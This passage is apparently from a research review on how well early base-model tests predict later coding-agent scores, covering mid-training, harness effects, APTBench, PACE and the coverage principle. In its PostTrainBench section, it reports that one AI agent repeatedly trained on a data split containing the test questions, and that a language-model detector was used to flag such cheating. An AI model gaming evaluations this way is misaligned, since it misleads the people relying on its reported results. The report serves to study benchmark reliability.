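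The researchers also checked whether Lightning's lead lasted through the start of reinforcement learning. They trained the original and mid-trained versions for 20 steps on tasks with automatic checks, such as coding and tool use. The lead persisted on SWE-bench Verified, where the original went from 61.2% to 60.4% and the mid-trained version from 63.2% to 63.0%. Neither version improved, and the researchers say that 20 steps with a single random seed can't show whether mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning.

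### One harness can hide the gain

Most of the study's SWE-bench results come from the OpenHands harness, but the researchers also ran the fine-tuned models in five others. The table shows SWE-bench Verified scores for Super after short SFT and Lightning after full SFT, each with and without mid-training (65 billion tokens for Super and 100 billion for Lightning).

| Harness | Super, without | Super, with | Lightning, without | Lightning, with |
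|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 71.3 | 71.9 | 59.7 | 63.5 |
| Pi | 57.4 | 67.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| OpenCode | 54.4 | 65.8 | 52.0 | 63.1 |
| Hermes | 59.8 | 63.2 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Codex | 48.4 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 53.8 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 60.9 |

Mid-training appears to do almost nothing for Super in OpenHands, where the gain is 0.6 points, but the average gain in the other five harnesses is 8.6 points. A developer who tested only in OpenHands would have concluded that 65 billion tokens of training had barely helped on this benchmark. The main advantage of the mid-trained models is that their scores drop less when they move to another harness, which matters if users will choose their own harness.

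The trajectories account for most of this improvement in Lightning. Mid-training on everything else raises its average over the six harnesses only from 48.1% to 49.9%, while the full mix raises it to 59.8%. The trajectories came from many harnesses, but the researchers did not try the same number from a single harness, so they can't tell whether that variety matters.

### What the base-model scores showed

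Ordinary base benchmarks did not show these gains. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training, Super's average was almost unchanged in general knowledge (79.7 to 79.8) and mathematics (86.4 to 87.0), and slightly lower in common sense (87.5 to 86.7) and code (80.8 to 79.6). The code average combines HumanEval and MBPP, which test short functions, so the model got slightly worse at writing these even as it improved at repairing repositories in every harness.

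For Lightning, benchmark scores were a misleading guide to agent ability. At the learning rate the researchers chose for it, 100 billion tokens of mid-training lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 79.7 to 61.7. A developer selecting checkpoints by that score would have rejected the better agent. The drop could still matter for other uses, and the study doesn't report whether SFT reverses it.

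The researchers also tracked four measures closer to agent work, and all improved. Bits per byte at the decisive steps of DeepSWE runs fell from 0.171 to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens and to 0.140 after 500 billion. RepoBench rose from 70.1 to 72.4 over the whole run, and bits per byte on unseen repositories fell from 0.238 to 0.217. On LoCoDiff, where a model reads a file's history of changes and writes out its final state, exact matches rose from zero to 26.8%.

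Even so, the researchers found that these measures did not follow the results after SFT closely enough to guide their decisions. The likelihood of decisive steps came closest, but even that was not good enough, which is a notable admission because many of the researchers also worked on the paper that introduced it. They give no correlations, so it is hard to say how far the measures fell short.

LoCoDiff shows how such a measure can mislead. Lightning reached 29.8% exact matches in a separate run of only 10 billion tokens, with code changes making up half of the data. It scored lower after 500 billion tokens of the full mix, which contains only 3% code changes. A developer aiming for the highest LoCoDiff score would fill the mix with code changes, whether or not that produced a better agent.

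### What a low score without training can rule out

Nemotron-Nano and Nemotron-Super solved no SWE-bench Verified tasks from a cold start. After Yu and colleagues trained them for 1,000 steps, the models solved 28.5% and 53.1%, respectively. The initial results show only that the models' success rates were zero or very low before this training, with that prompt and harness.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider comparison. It tests whether AI agents can post-train other models. Each agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and up to ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, and has to find its own data and train the model. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The third column of scores is for models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the study.

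| Benchmark | Untrained, chat format | Untrained, few-shot prompt | After brief training | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
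| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

In the chat format, the base models score 8.5% on GPQA, far below the 25% that guessing would give. They must often have failed to give a readable answer, so the score is a poor measure of their knowledge of science. Few-shot prompts without the chat format raise the score to 22.6%. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers would be enough to raise the overall average from 7.5% to around 30%.

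Few-shot prompts do not help with function calls, the benchmark closest to agent work. Three of the four base models score zero there even with examples. The fourth, Gemma-3-4B, scores 6.7%, but its official post-trained version scores 67%, the lowest of the four. SmolLM3-3B goes from zero to 84%, and the two Qwen3 models reach about 94%, judging by the average in the table. In the cold start on SWE-bench Verified, too, the only model that scored above zero before training was not the best after it.

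Some of the gains after brief training may not be genuine. The public BFCL data include a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and one agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on it. Rank and colleagues use a language model to detect such cheating and give flagged runs the untrained model's score, but they warn that the detector can miss cheating or flag legitimate runs. Of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs flagged, 8 were on HumanEval, which may have lowered that average. The official versions are firmer evidence that the base models could learn the task, since they don't depend on these runs.

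Low scores after brief training are not conclusive either, because longer and better post-training can produce abilities that brief training does not. On AIME and creative writing, the models that Opus 4.6 trained do no better than the untrained base models with a few-shot prompt, while the official versions of the same base models score far higher.

A high score after training shows that a developer can get the ability from this base model with this data, but not that the model had it before. Nemotron-Super may already have been able to repair code and needed to learn only the protocol, or it may have learned part of the repair work from the 16.8 billion tokens. It succeeded when started at the decisive step, which suggests that it already had much of the skill.

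Which explanation is right hardly matters for choosing a checkpoint. It matters much more to a developer who wants to publish a base model's weights and argue that the model lacks some dangerous ability. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them, and Rank and colleagues put the graphics processor cost of one of their ten-hour runs at about $30 or less. The developer's argument is therefore weak if it rests on a low score without training. It would be stronger if the score stayed low after serious attempts to train the ability, though only against people with similar data, skill and computing power.

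## How well early scores predict later agent scores

The main argument for any early test is that its scores correlate with those of finished agents. Two teams have calculated this correlation for *APTBench*, on almost entirely different sets of models, and both found it high. But each team used only a few models, which differ in size, age and post-training as well as in whatever the test measures.

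### APTBench on two sets of models

Qin and colleagues plotted base models' *APTBench* scores against the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. They report high Pearson correlations with low p-values for both halves of *APTBench*, but weak correlations for MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus. Only six of the twelve models in their comparison of general benchmarks also appear in their *APTBench* results tables, partly because companies have not released some of the base versions.

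Leaving out the question types with the longest inputs made the correlations stronger. For software, these are the next-plan and next-command questions. Weak handling of long inputs may not be the only cause, since GLM-4.5, one of the best of these models on SWE-bench Verified, had the suspicious zero on next commands. Without the two long types, its software average rises from 40.3 to 48.1, moving it from just below Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6.4 points above it. These two types are also the only ones taken from logs of agents at work, so the questions closest to the later task did not improve the prediction.

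Yu and colleagues repeated the test on their ten pairs of base and post-trained models. Only two of these base models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air, were among the fourteen that Qin and colleagues had tested. The rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.879 for the software average and 0.903 for the research average. The result is more credible because it comes from a team with a competing method. The table shows the correlation for each type of software question and the results of the team's audit of four types.

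| Question type | Judged invalid (%) | ρ with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Setup plan | – | 0.818 |
| Setup command | – | 0.842 |
| Setup error | 90.5 | 0.770 |
| Next plan | 33.3 | 0.806 |
| Next command | – | 0.232 |
| Bug location | – | 0.377 |
| Fix patch | 27.2 | 0.830 |
| Test patch | 42.5 | 0.316 |

The low correlations for bug location and test patches are unsurprising, since most models in the original study scored close to chance on them. Next commands have the lowest correlation, perhaps because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sensible alternative.

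In the research half, the correlations range from 0.491 to 0.988. The highest is for final answers in Chinese, scored by ROUGE. This task, in which a model reads a completed web search and writes a short answer, has little in common with repairing a repository. But its scores rank the ten models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified, except that two adjacent models are swapped. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a test measures the skills of a coding agent, because the test may measure something more general that better models also have.

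The correlation also depends on how the answers are scored. For the same English final answers, it is 0.646 with exact match and 0.903 with ROUGE.

Correlations are also fairly low for the research questions on choosing a report plan (0.491) and choosing the best report (0.650 in English and 0.515 in Chinese). The later scores come from a coding benchmark, and a model could judge reports well without being good at fixing bugs, so the low correlations don't show that the questions are poor tests of research ability.

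### How flawed questions can still rank models

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 multiple-choice questions and judged 727 (43.2%) invalid, meaning that the official answer is wrong or is not the only correct one. In one next-plan question, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again," but only A is marked correct. The setup-error questions were by far the worst, with 133 of 147 judged invalid. One is about how a dataset was processed, but its official answer is to reinstall a software package.

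The audit has weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues wrote the criteria with the help of AI agents and applied them through automated review, which ran code and inspected repositories where necessary. They do not report how often human reviewers agreed with the verdicts. They also had a reason to look for faults, because they present their Patch MCQ as a stricter alternative. Qin and colleagues describe human checks of the same questions. People with no stake in either method could recheck a random sample to show how far to trust the 43.2% figure.

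Even if the figure is right, *APTBench* can still rank models well. Suppose a share f of the questions is useless, and every model scores c on them. A model that scores a on the valid questions then has an overall score of

(1 − f)a + fc.

This preserves the order of the models but shrinks the gaps between them. With f = 0.432, a true gap of 10 points becomes 5.7. Sampling error stays about the same, so the benchmark needs roughly three times as many questions to separate two models as reliably as it would with the full gap.

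The setup-error questions are different because models' answers to the invalid ones are far from random. In the original study, Kimi K2 chose the official answer to 126 of the 147 questions. If only 14 questions are valid, at least 112 of those answers were to the 133 invalid questions (84%), so something in the invalid questions evidently points to the official answer.

The damaged options may give away the official plan, whether or not it solves the user's problem. Strong models are probably better at spotting the undamaged plan, and they also tend to become better agents, so the question type can have a correlation of 0.770 without measuring the ability to solve setup errors. Alternatively, many official answers may be reasonable but not uniquely correct, or the audit may have been too strict.

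Such flaws may not matter much to a developer who only wants a ranking, but they matter more when deciding what to train on. A developer who sees a low setup-error score might add data on installation problems, when the model could instead be poor at comparing four similar lists.

### What ten models can show

A correlation calculated from ten models is uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for Spearman's ρ comes from converting it to

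z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

adding and subtracting 1.96√(1.06/(n − 3)), and converting the two results back. For n = 10, the amount to add and subtract is 0.76. The table applies this to correlations with SWE-bench Verified that Yu and colleagues report without intervals.

| Measure | ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| *APTBench*, research average | 0.903 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
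| *APTBench*, software average | 0.879 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| RepoBench XFirst | 0.830 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| *APTBench*, next command | 0.232 | −0.48 to 0.76 |

The first four measures clearly help predict later scores for models like these, but it is much less clear which of the four is best. All the measures use the same ten models, so the differences between them could be real even though their intervals overlap, but those differences come from only a few pairs of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a ρ of 0.964 without ties means the measure puts two or three of those pairs in the wrong order.

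The order of the post-trained models is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3 score within 2.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, and Kimi-K2, Nemotron-Ultra and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B within 2.1. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. If an early test ranked the models' true abilities perfectly, but the published order within each of these two groups was random, the test's ρ would average about 0.95. If the published order was reversed in both groups, ρ would be 0.90. Differences between correlations in this range are therefore weak evidence that one test is better than another.

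An appendix table by Yu and colleagues may mislabel correlations with Terminal-Bench as correlations with SWE-bench Verified. For the measures at the decisive step, Patch MCQ and prefix-conditioned pass@32, the table gives 0.80 and 0.93 with DeepSWE prefixes and 0.90 and 0.82 with SWE-bench Verified prefixes, all lower than in the main results. All four values match the correlations with Terminal-Bench in the paper's other tables. The figures for SWE-bench Pro prefixes, 0.61 and 0.83, are in the same column, so they may also describe Terminal-Bench. If so, they are not evidence that the two measures predict SWE-bench Verified less well when the prefixes come from a different source of runs.

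### Model size as a predictor

Larger models tend to make better agents, so an early test should predict later scores better than parameter count, which requires no testing. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report this comparison, but together their papers give the sizes of five of the ten models. The table compares size with two of the early measures, both using DeepSWE runs. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with the post-trained scores, calculated from these five models.

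| Base model | Parameters (billions) | Post-trained, SWE-bench Verified (%) | Patch MCQ (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 | 52.0 | 34.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 69.2 | 38.8 | 25.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 57.6 | 35.6 | 10.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 550 | 70.7 | 46.1 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,000 | 71.3 | 40.5 | 21.7 |
| *ρ with post-trained score* | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0.67 |

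On these five models, model size predicts later agent scores as well as Patch MCQ does and better than pass@32 does. The other five models include two smaller Nemotron models and two DeepSeek models, and in each family the larger model is also the better agent. Size could therefore explain much of the agreement between early and later scores.

The mistakes differ, however. Ranking by model size gets only one pair wrong, but it puts GLM-4.5-Air above Qwen, which scores 11.6 points higher after post-training. Patch MCQ and pass@32 both order this pair correctly. Patch MCQ's only mistake is to put Nemotron-Ultra above Kimi-K2, which scores 0.6 points higher. Pass@32 ties Gemma with GLM-4.5-Air and puts Kimi-K2 below both Nemotron-Ultra and Qwen, but the score differences in these pairs are also small. Swapping two neighbours lowers a rank correlation by the same amount whether the models are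 0.6 or 11.6 points apart, so two tests with similar correlations can differ greatly in usefulness.

Size is a much worse predictor for the four base models that *APTBench* later fine-tuned on identical data. Their sizes (9, 26, 30 and 35 billion parameters) have a rank correlation of only 0.4 with their scores after fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B is the smallest, but it beat both Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ASAP scores from before fine-tuning put all four in the right order. The early test gave information here that size did not, though four models are too few to prove much.

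A partial correlation measures what a test adds to size. If r is the correlation between test and later score, s between size and later score, and t between test and size, it is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

If a test's scores correlate at 0.90 with later agent scores, and model size correlates at 0.85 with both, the partial correlation after controlling for size is 0.64. The test still adds information beyond size, but much less than a reader would expect from the 0.90 correlation. Researchers would need many more than ten models to estimate the partial correlation reliably.

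The problem is greatest for a developer comparing checkpoints of one model, because these are all the same size and tend to have similar scores. By the earlier formula for bunched scores, a correlation of 0.96 across all models falls to about 0.57 among candidates whose early-test scores have a fifth of the spread. This may be why likelihood at the decisive step, which predicted agent scores so well across companies, was not reliable enough to guide decisions in NVIDIA's mid-training study.

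### Post-training, harnesses and familiar formats

Every company post-trains its models differently, and published scores often come from different harnesses. Yu and colleagues point out that several model families have more than one post-trained release, and that choosing a different one could change the ranking. They pair the base version of Kimi K2 with Kimi-K2-Thinking, and the base version of Hy3-Preview with the later Hy3.

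The harness alone can change the result considerably. Post-trained Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B scored 49.4% in SWE-agent, compared with its published 69.2%. Replacing only that published score with the SWE-agent score lowers the rank correlation of prefix-conditioned pass@32 from 0.951 to 0.84. This replacement is unfair to Qwen, because other models' scores might also fall in SWE-agent, but it shows how much a single score can change a correlation based on ten models.

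Differences in post-training mostly add noise, which makes an early test look worse than it is. Familiarity with the test format can make it look better than it is. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for including data relevant to an evaluation in a model's training. They distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves and do not regard it as malpractice, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. Newer models appeared to score higher on MMLU than older ones for the same amount of pretraining compute. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for this training, old and new models followed the same trend.

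For agents, a similar difference could raise both the early and the later score. A company that adds agent logs to its pretraining data probably also puts more effort into post-training its models as agents. Training on the logs helps the base model predict recorded agent runs, which improves its likelihood score, and the post-training improves the final agent. The two scores would then be correlated even if the logs contributed nothing to the agent's ability. This hardly matters to someone choosing between companies' finished models, but a developer who added more logs because of the correlation might not get a better agent.

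The paper also bears on Qin and colleagues' claim that agent ability emerges at a critical model size. Many apparent cases of emergence, where an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow, largely vanished after the adjustment. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller model size. The jump in *APTBench* scores between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B might also shrink if both models had the same practice with multiple-choice questions, but nobody has published this test.

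### Public code and the reliability of SWE-bench Verified

A model may have seen the answers during pretraining. The correct answers to the bug-location, fix-patch and test-patch questions in *APTBench*, which make up 42% of its software half, come from public patches in SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both subsets of SWE-bench, so a model that has memorized the patches could score higher on both the early test and the later agent test. This would raise the correlation between the two scores even if the models did not differ in skill.

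Results with other tasks suggest that memory of public fixes is not the main reason for the high correlations. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so such memory can't easily explain success on them. Yu and colleagues found that two of their three measures predicted SWE-bench Verified scores better with runs from DeepSWE than with runs from SWE-bench Verified itself. For Decisive-Action BPB, the correlation was 0.964 with DeepSWE runs and 0.915 with SWE-bench Verified runs. Memory may still affect the agent scores that the measures are meant to predict.

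Developers can check new training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 evaluation tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check covers only the added tasks, and the base model's pretraining data may already include the issue behind a benchmark task, along with its discussion and fix, from the public web. Searching several trillion tokens of pretraining data for paraphrases is much harder, and usually only the company that trained the model can do it.

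Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would make this problem worse. An issue might call for a clearer error message while the hidden test accepts only the original developer's exact wording. A model that has memorized the original patch then passes, while one that writes an equally clear message fails. Tests can also be too lenient and accept a fix that breaks something they don't check. If a fault affects all models equally, it shrinks the gaps between them, as invalid questions do in *APTBench*. If it favours models that have memorized the patches, it can change their ranking.

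Yu and colleagues list all ten post-trained models' scores on two other agent benchmarks, which offer a partial check on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, calculated from these scores, is 0.964. The ranking is therefore not specific to the 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified, although both benchmarks use public code and might share some faults. The gaps between models' scores are less consistent across the two benchmarks. Gemma scores 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

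The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only 0.83. Decisive-Action BPB, measured on the base models, predicts the Terminal-Bench ranking equally well, and prefix-conditioned pass@32 does better, at 0.93. For these ten models, both base-model tests predicted command-line performance at least as well as a full coding benchmark run after post-training. This is some of the strongest evidence for the early measures, though the small sample and the effect of model size limit it too.

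### PACE and prediction from unrelated questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) selects 100 existing questions whose scores best predict scores on an agent benchmark, rather than building questions from agents' work. It selects them from a pool of about 59,700 questions from 19 benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, short coding problems, tool calls and visual puzzles.

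*PACE* makes two selections. The first ranks each question by |ρᵢ|, the strength of the rank correlation between models' scores on question i and their scores on the agent benchmark. The second also uses hᵢ, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across the whole pool, and ranks questions by

hᵢ × |ρᵢ|.

Song and colleagues fit a regression on each of the two selections to predict the agent score, then take a weighted average of the two predictions. To keep the regressions from fitting noise in the agent scores, they fit them to many versions of each model's average score, each calculated from a random resample of the benchmark's tasks.

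With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. For thirteen models, about 1% of unrelated questions would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more in either direction. In a pool of 59,700, that is about 600 questions, six times as many as *PACE* needs. Song and colleagues therefore leave out one of fourteen models, select questions and fit the regression on the other thirteen, and predict the score of the model left out. They repeat this for every model.

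| Agent benchmark | What agents do | Mean error (points) | ρ | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix issues | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix issues that may include images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4 |
| SWT-Bench | Write tests that reproduce bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1 |

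All the agent scores come from the same harness, which removes one of the problems with published scores. SWE-bench Verified still has the lowest rank correlation, which falls from 0.67 to 0.39 without the resampling. The mean error is small, but the models' scores are so close together that even a small error can put them in the wrong order.

Running the 100 selected questions costs less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation, which for SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 at the prices Song and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

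The questions selected to predict SWE-bench Verified scores again show that a good predictor need not resemble the later task. Many are visual puzzles or questions about web pages, although the benchmark involves only text and code. Only 7 of the 100 test code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the fourteen models can already handle direct code editing, so questions about it barely distinguish between them. A developer could use the selected questions to estimate an agent score, but there is little reason to expect that training a model on visual puzzles would improve its bug fixing.

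*PACE* does not cover base models. All fourteen of its models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, can already work as agents. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor training checkpoints, but they have not tested this, and they warn that errors may grow for models unlike those used to fit the regression. Base models differ from those models in how well they follow instructions. The researchers classify every benchmark in the pool as requiring instruction following, so a base model could score low on questions it has the knowledge to answer.

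A developer could adapt the method by giving base models few-shot prompts and fitting the regression to the scores of their post-trained versions. This would require many pairs of base and post-trained models, preferably with the same post-training and harness. In the studies by Qin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, the largest set with identical training has four models.

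## Whether the base model limits the later agent

Every early test rests on an assumption about what post-training does. If post-training mostly selects behaviour that the base model can already produce, a developer can look for that behaviour in advance, but if it adds new abilities, a base model with a poor score may still become a strong agent. Yu and colleagues take the first view. They read earlier research as suggesting that "base-model mass bounds post-training gains", where mass means the probability a base model gives to good solutions. They designed the measures they use at the decisive step to capture this probability.

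A theory about repeated sampling and experiments with reinforcement learning, mostly on short mathematics and coding problems, support this view. Results from agents that use tools partly contradict it.

### Coverage and average loss

The theory comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. Let π(y | x) be the probability that some source of good responses answers prompt x with y, and let π̂(y | x) be the probability the base model gives to the same answer. The coverage profile is

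Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random prompt and y a response drawn from π. It is the share of good responses that the base model makes at least N times less likely than the source does, so a lower value is better.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and a verifier picks the best one, so rarer solutions need a larger N. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of samples is proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the source's success rate by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary, and extending the result from sampling to post-training relies on experiments.

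Average loss can fail to reflect coverage because it is a mean. Cross-entropy is the average of log(π/π̂) over good responses, plus a constant that depends only on the source. Coverage depends on how often log(π/π̂) exceeds log N.

Suppose ten bugs each have a single correct patch. Model A gives every correct patch a probability of 1/16, a loss of 4 bits each. Model B gives five of them a probability of 1/2, a loss of 1 bit each, and the other five a probability of 1/128, a loss of 7 bits each.

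| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (bits) | 4 | 4 |
| Cov₈ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cov₃₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Solved in 1 attempt | 6.3% | 25.4% |
| Solved within 8 attempts | 40.3% | 52.8% |
| Solved within 32 attempts | 87.3% | 61.1% |
| Solved within 512 attempts | 100% | 99.1% |

The models look equal by loss alone, but model B is better with a few attempts and model A is better with 32. With 512 attempts, the difference almost disappears.

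Long responses make the loss even less informative, because it adds up over every token. On a small graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in total loss between model and source grew in proportion to problem length, while coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the loss kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best for repeated sampling.

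Yu and colleagues justify Decisive-Action BPB by the coverage principle, but it is an average log loss, so two base models with the same score could differ in the way A and B do. Prefix-conditioned pass@K is closer to the theory because it counts the tasks a model solves within K attempts. Calculating coverage itself requires the source's own probabilities, which companies with closed models don't release. For runs by an open-weight agent, though, a developer could compute both the agent's and the base model's probabilities and report how often their ratio exceeds N. Decisive-Action BPB did rank ten base models well, so loss and coverage may be correlated when the models differ a lot.

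### Experiments that suggest a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For mathematics, they used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

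The same shift appeared within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its correct solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

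Training turned something like model A in the example into something like model B. This may be partly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur during training. These experiments sampled eight responses to each problem. If the model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it would fail all eight times 94% of the time, so training mostly strengthens the solutions to easier problems.

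Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled much more and compared the results question by question. They mainly studied ProRL, a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. With between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, the second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Both solved another 2,388, so the starting model could already solve 98% of the questions that the trained model solved. The table gives results for the first version.

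| Task | Attempts | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The AIME result is weaker than it looks. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 8,192 random guesses per question would get almost every question right at least once. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers are more varied is more likely to hit the right one by luck. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers were much less varied than its starting model's. They acknowledge that a benchmark that checks only the final answer may accept faulty reasoning.

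Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the model's reasoning. Among the AIME problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, five of the six clear cases had at least one correct derivation. They saw the same trend in code, which is harder to pass by luck. However, their coding comparisons start from models that had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning. ProRL's starting model had also learned from a stronger model's outputs. Much of the evidence that the base model sets a ceiling therefore comes from models that had already had some post-training.

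Supervised fine-tuning gave different results from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with each method and allowed 256 attempts per problem. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems, the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 55.2%, and the version trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 66.9%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

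If the base model sets a ceiling on the later agent, that ceiling applies to reinforcement learning on its own. Developers often fine-tune agents on runs by a stronger model, which can contain solutions that the base model would almost never have written. NVIDIA, for example, used runs by GLM-5.2 in its mid-training study.

### Skills in new combinations

Even reinforcement learning alone sometimes takes a model beyond the limits of its base model. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

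One explanation is that a model can have all the parts of a solution but almost never put them together. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination and use the skill in new settings. A test for complete solutions before reinforcement learning would have found few or none, although the models had already learned the individual functions.

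*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested how much extra training such combinations need. The researchers first trained a model on component skills, then gave it between 50 and 12,800 examples of the composite task, less than a tenth of those available. They call the amount of training needed to combine the skills "remarkably low". In both experiments the researchers deliberately taught the components, whereas a developer starting with a pretrained model would first have to find out which components it has. The components can also fail separately. According to *Primitives and Paths*, another study found that reinforcement learning in mathematics mainly improved how well a model carried out solutions it already knew, while weak planning held it back on unfamiliar problems.

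An agent's work consists largely of such combinations. Fixing parse_port, for example, takes a search, an edit and a test. A base model may manage each of these alone, but the agent has to do them in order and use each result.

### Agents that search and act

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) directly tested whether the base model limits the later agent, using a small search agent. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, with a tool that searches ten paragraphs per question. They trained one with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations built from the dataset's annotations. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of three kinds, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available.

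An agent can plan both searches for a comparison question from the start, but for a bridge question it needs the result of the first search before it can make the second. For example, to find where the designer of the Larkholm Bridge was born, an agent must first learn who the designer was. The mathematics questions serve as a control because they allow no tool and were not part of the training.

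| Questions | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | Newly solved | No longer solved | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what an agent can do, specifically on tasks that need sequential searches. Their results support this only weakly. In the control, where the training shouldn't matter, three questions changed in each direction. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together show ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence for a real gain on search tasks, but the gain was the same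 for comparison and bridge questions, so it doesn't show that training helps specifically with sequential searches.

They also offer an explanation that is closer to the ceiling view than their main claim is. In their analysis, training shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and the improvement came mainly from how it combined the retrieved information.

The supervised version did worse than the reinforcement learning version on bridge questions. It missed nine that the reinforcement learning version solved, while the reverse happened once. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Brief fine-tuning on poorly chosen demonstrations may therefore hide ability as well as reveal it, which is a risk for developers who fine-tune candidate models before testing them.

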